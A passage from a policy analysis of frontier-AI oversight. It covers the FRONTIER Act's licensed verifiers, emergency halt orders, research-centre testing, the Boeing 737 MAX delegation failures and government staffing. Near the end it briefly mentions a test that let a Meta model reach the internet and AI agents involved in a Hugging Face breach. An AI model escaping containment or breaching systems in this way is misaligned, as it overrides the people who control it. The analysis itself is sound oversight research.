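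The bill is weaker on what happens after an ordinary bad report. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when developers must make corrections. The bill bans any payment for the yearly audit that depends on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulation. It also lets developers choose their verifiers and does not limit how often they can change them.

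A verifier would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail, but they have no special authority to decide how many lives a useful model may put at risk. The bill would give much of that decision to a company that the developer has hired.

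### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

Only the Commerce Secretary could order a halt under the FRONTIER Act. The order could stop or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. It would require an imminent risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could therefore act before anyone was harmed, which would be difficult under the AI Kill Switch Act.

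The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days after a preliminary determination, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limits or conditions.

Developers would get a hearing at which the Secretary had to share the evidence and justify the order. But the Secretary would have 30 days to rule, and courts could review a provisional order only if the developer made a constitutional claim. Under this bill, Commerce could therefore repeat the 18-day June controls and lift them before any judge or hearing officer had looked at the evidence. It would, however, have to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

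The bill would also make this the only way for officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if Commerce used an export-control letter for that purpose. Officials might try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as the risk of foreign spying that Lutnick cited in June.

The sponsors are still revising the bill. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have overridden new state requirements for AI audits and was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The updated version would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, as Broadband Breakfast reports, so a state could require a stricter audit.

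Even if Congress passed the bill soon, it would take time to get verifiers in place. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### Research centres and the NSA's classified test

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models, as an outside check on the NSA's double role of setting and applying the classified hacking standard. The Defense Department would designate the centres. They would report on models, but federal agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision.

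Mingyan (Iris) Liu's proposal lists four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and federal contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, which is an advantage over a commercial auditor.

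These research centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. The Pentagon research office under Emil Michael, a public critic of Anthropic's chief executive, is the main sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. Any of these centres could probably catch a technical mistake in the NSA's test, but might find it harder to tell its sponsor that the threshold was wrong. It would help to give a civilian agency the contract for this work and to require the NSA to explain in writing any decision to reject a centre's findings.

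| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act verifier | Research centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the assessor | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The Defense Department |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | The developer | The government |
| What the assessor sees | Not specified | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The classified standard and the model |
| Who reads the result | Not specified, though a board committee reviews compliance | The Under Secretary and the developer, then the public in redacted form | The deciding agencies |
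| What follows a bad result | Not specified | Proposed corrections, or a referral to the Commerce Secretary | A possible "covered frontier model" label, which only leads to a request for early access |

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has used manufacturers' engineers to help certify aircraft for decades. Since 2009 it has authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf, while Boeing pays and manages them. By the time of the crashes the unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it.

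The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first gave Boeing responsibility for 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, which set out how a company will show that an aircraft meets the rules. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

MCAS, a system on the aircraft, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface much further. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change. According to the inspector general, key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not know, and Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing it.

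The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees whom the FAA had authorised knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure from the company.

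A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union did.

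Delegation helps to explain why the FAA did not understand the system before the first crash. It does not explain the agency's failure in the months after December, when it had its own estimate of the danger and full power to act. Better auditors would help an AI agency understand a model, but would not help it act on a danger it already knew about.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. Boeing's managers may not interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings on critical systems. Separately, in 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it let Boeing resume part of that work only in September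 2025.

These changes, particularly the duty to disclose, would suit AI well. A developer may alter a model or its safeguards many times between a verifier's six-monthly reports, and each change could invalidate an earlier finding, as the change to MCAS did. Developers should have to report important changes directly to the government. The internal safety teams under the Accord also need a protected way to reach officials. Boeing's authorised employees kept quiet despite a formal duty to the FAA, and the AI companies' teams have no such duty.

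### Pay, speed and numbers

An outside auditor that charges developers fees could offer salaries close to what the developers pay, which no agency on the federal pay scale can do. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former engineers from AI companies and people with experience in insurance.

If five developers each paid for 20 specialists at $500,000 a person, each developer would spend $10 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the AI spending of a company that barely met the bill's $10 billion threshold. Together they would fund 100 specialists, the low end of what the government would need to do all the testing itself.

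A verifier could also start work sooner than an outside agency, because it would already have accounts on the developer's systems and know how they work. If Anthropic had used a verifier in June, officials might have had an independent check of Amazon's finding before sending the letter.

### Dependence on clients and a small pool of experts

An auditor that annoys its client may lose the contract, even if its fee does not depend on the result. The danger is greater in a market of about five clients, where an auditor with two of them would lose half its income if one left.

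There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, and that governments can improve it. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal readings as just within the limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report illegal pollution as within the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution.

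Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging a frontier model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so nobody can be sure which change mattered most. But Congress could easily copy the arrangement. Developers would pay into a fund, and the Under Secretary would assign the verifiers and replace them every few years.

Finding enough independent people would be harder. The testing contractor Irregular has worked with OpenAI and also ran the misconfigured test that let a Meta model reach the internet. Engineers who have left a developer may still own its shares. The bill would ban financial interests between a developer and its yearly auditor, which would probably stop Scale from auditing Meta. Strict rules like this are right, but they would reduce an already small pool of auditors. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether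 they are independent.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would do the work and few insurers would cover it, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful, so verifiers' care would depend more on the threat of losing their licences.

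Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent checks and records made as events happen. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' surviving notes helped investigators trace the breach, which supports the point about records. An auditor who visits twice a year can reconstruct such events only if the developer keeps complete logs and cannot alter them afterwards.

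### What the government has to keep

Federal contracting rules reserve some work for government employees, such as setting policy and making decisions that bind the public. These rules would not directly cover a verifier that a developer hires, but the reasoning behind them still applies.

| Task | Who outside government could do it | What the government should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Contractors, universities and research centres | The choice of dangers to test, and a set of secret questions |
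| Running routine tests | Licensed verifiers | The ability to repeat a sample |
| Watching models inside a company | The company's own team, with a verifier checking its work | Direct reports of serious incidents and important changes |
| Checking a repair | A verifier that had not previously approved the model | The conditions for a restart |
| Confirming that a model has stopped | Outside data-centre and forensic engineers | Control of the inspection and responsibility for the finding |
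| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Nobody | The whole task |
| Ordering or lifting a halt | Nobody | The whole task |

Repeating a sample of a verifier's tests takes a fair amount of work. If five of 100 reported results are wrong, an agency that repeats 20 tests at random has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and would have to repeat 45 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Repeating tests also cannot reveal one that the verifier should have run but didn't, so someone in government has to know the subject well enough to ask for it.

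CAISSI would need only about nine evaluators to repeat a fifth of the routine tests, compared with 44 to run them all, but it would also need a team ready for emergencies. That team would have 24 evaluators, eight for each of CAISSI's three risk areas, and they could repeat the verifiers' tests when there was no emergency. With perhaps 20 more people to write the government's own tests and ten to license and inspect verifiers, the total would be 54, about half of what the government would need to do everything itself. CAISSI could reach that total with the 34 new posts in the White House's request.
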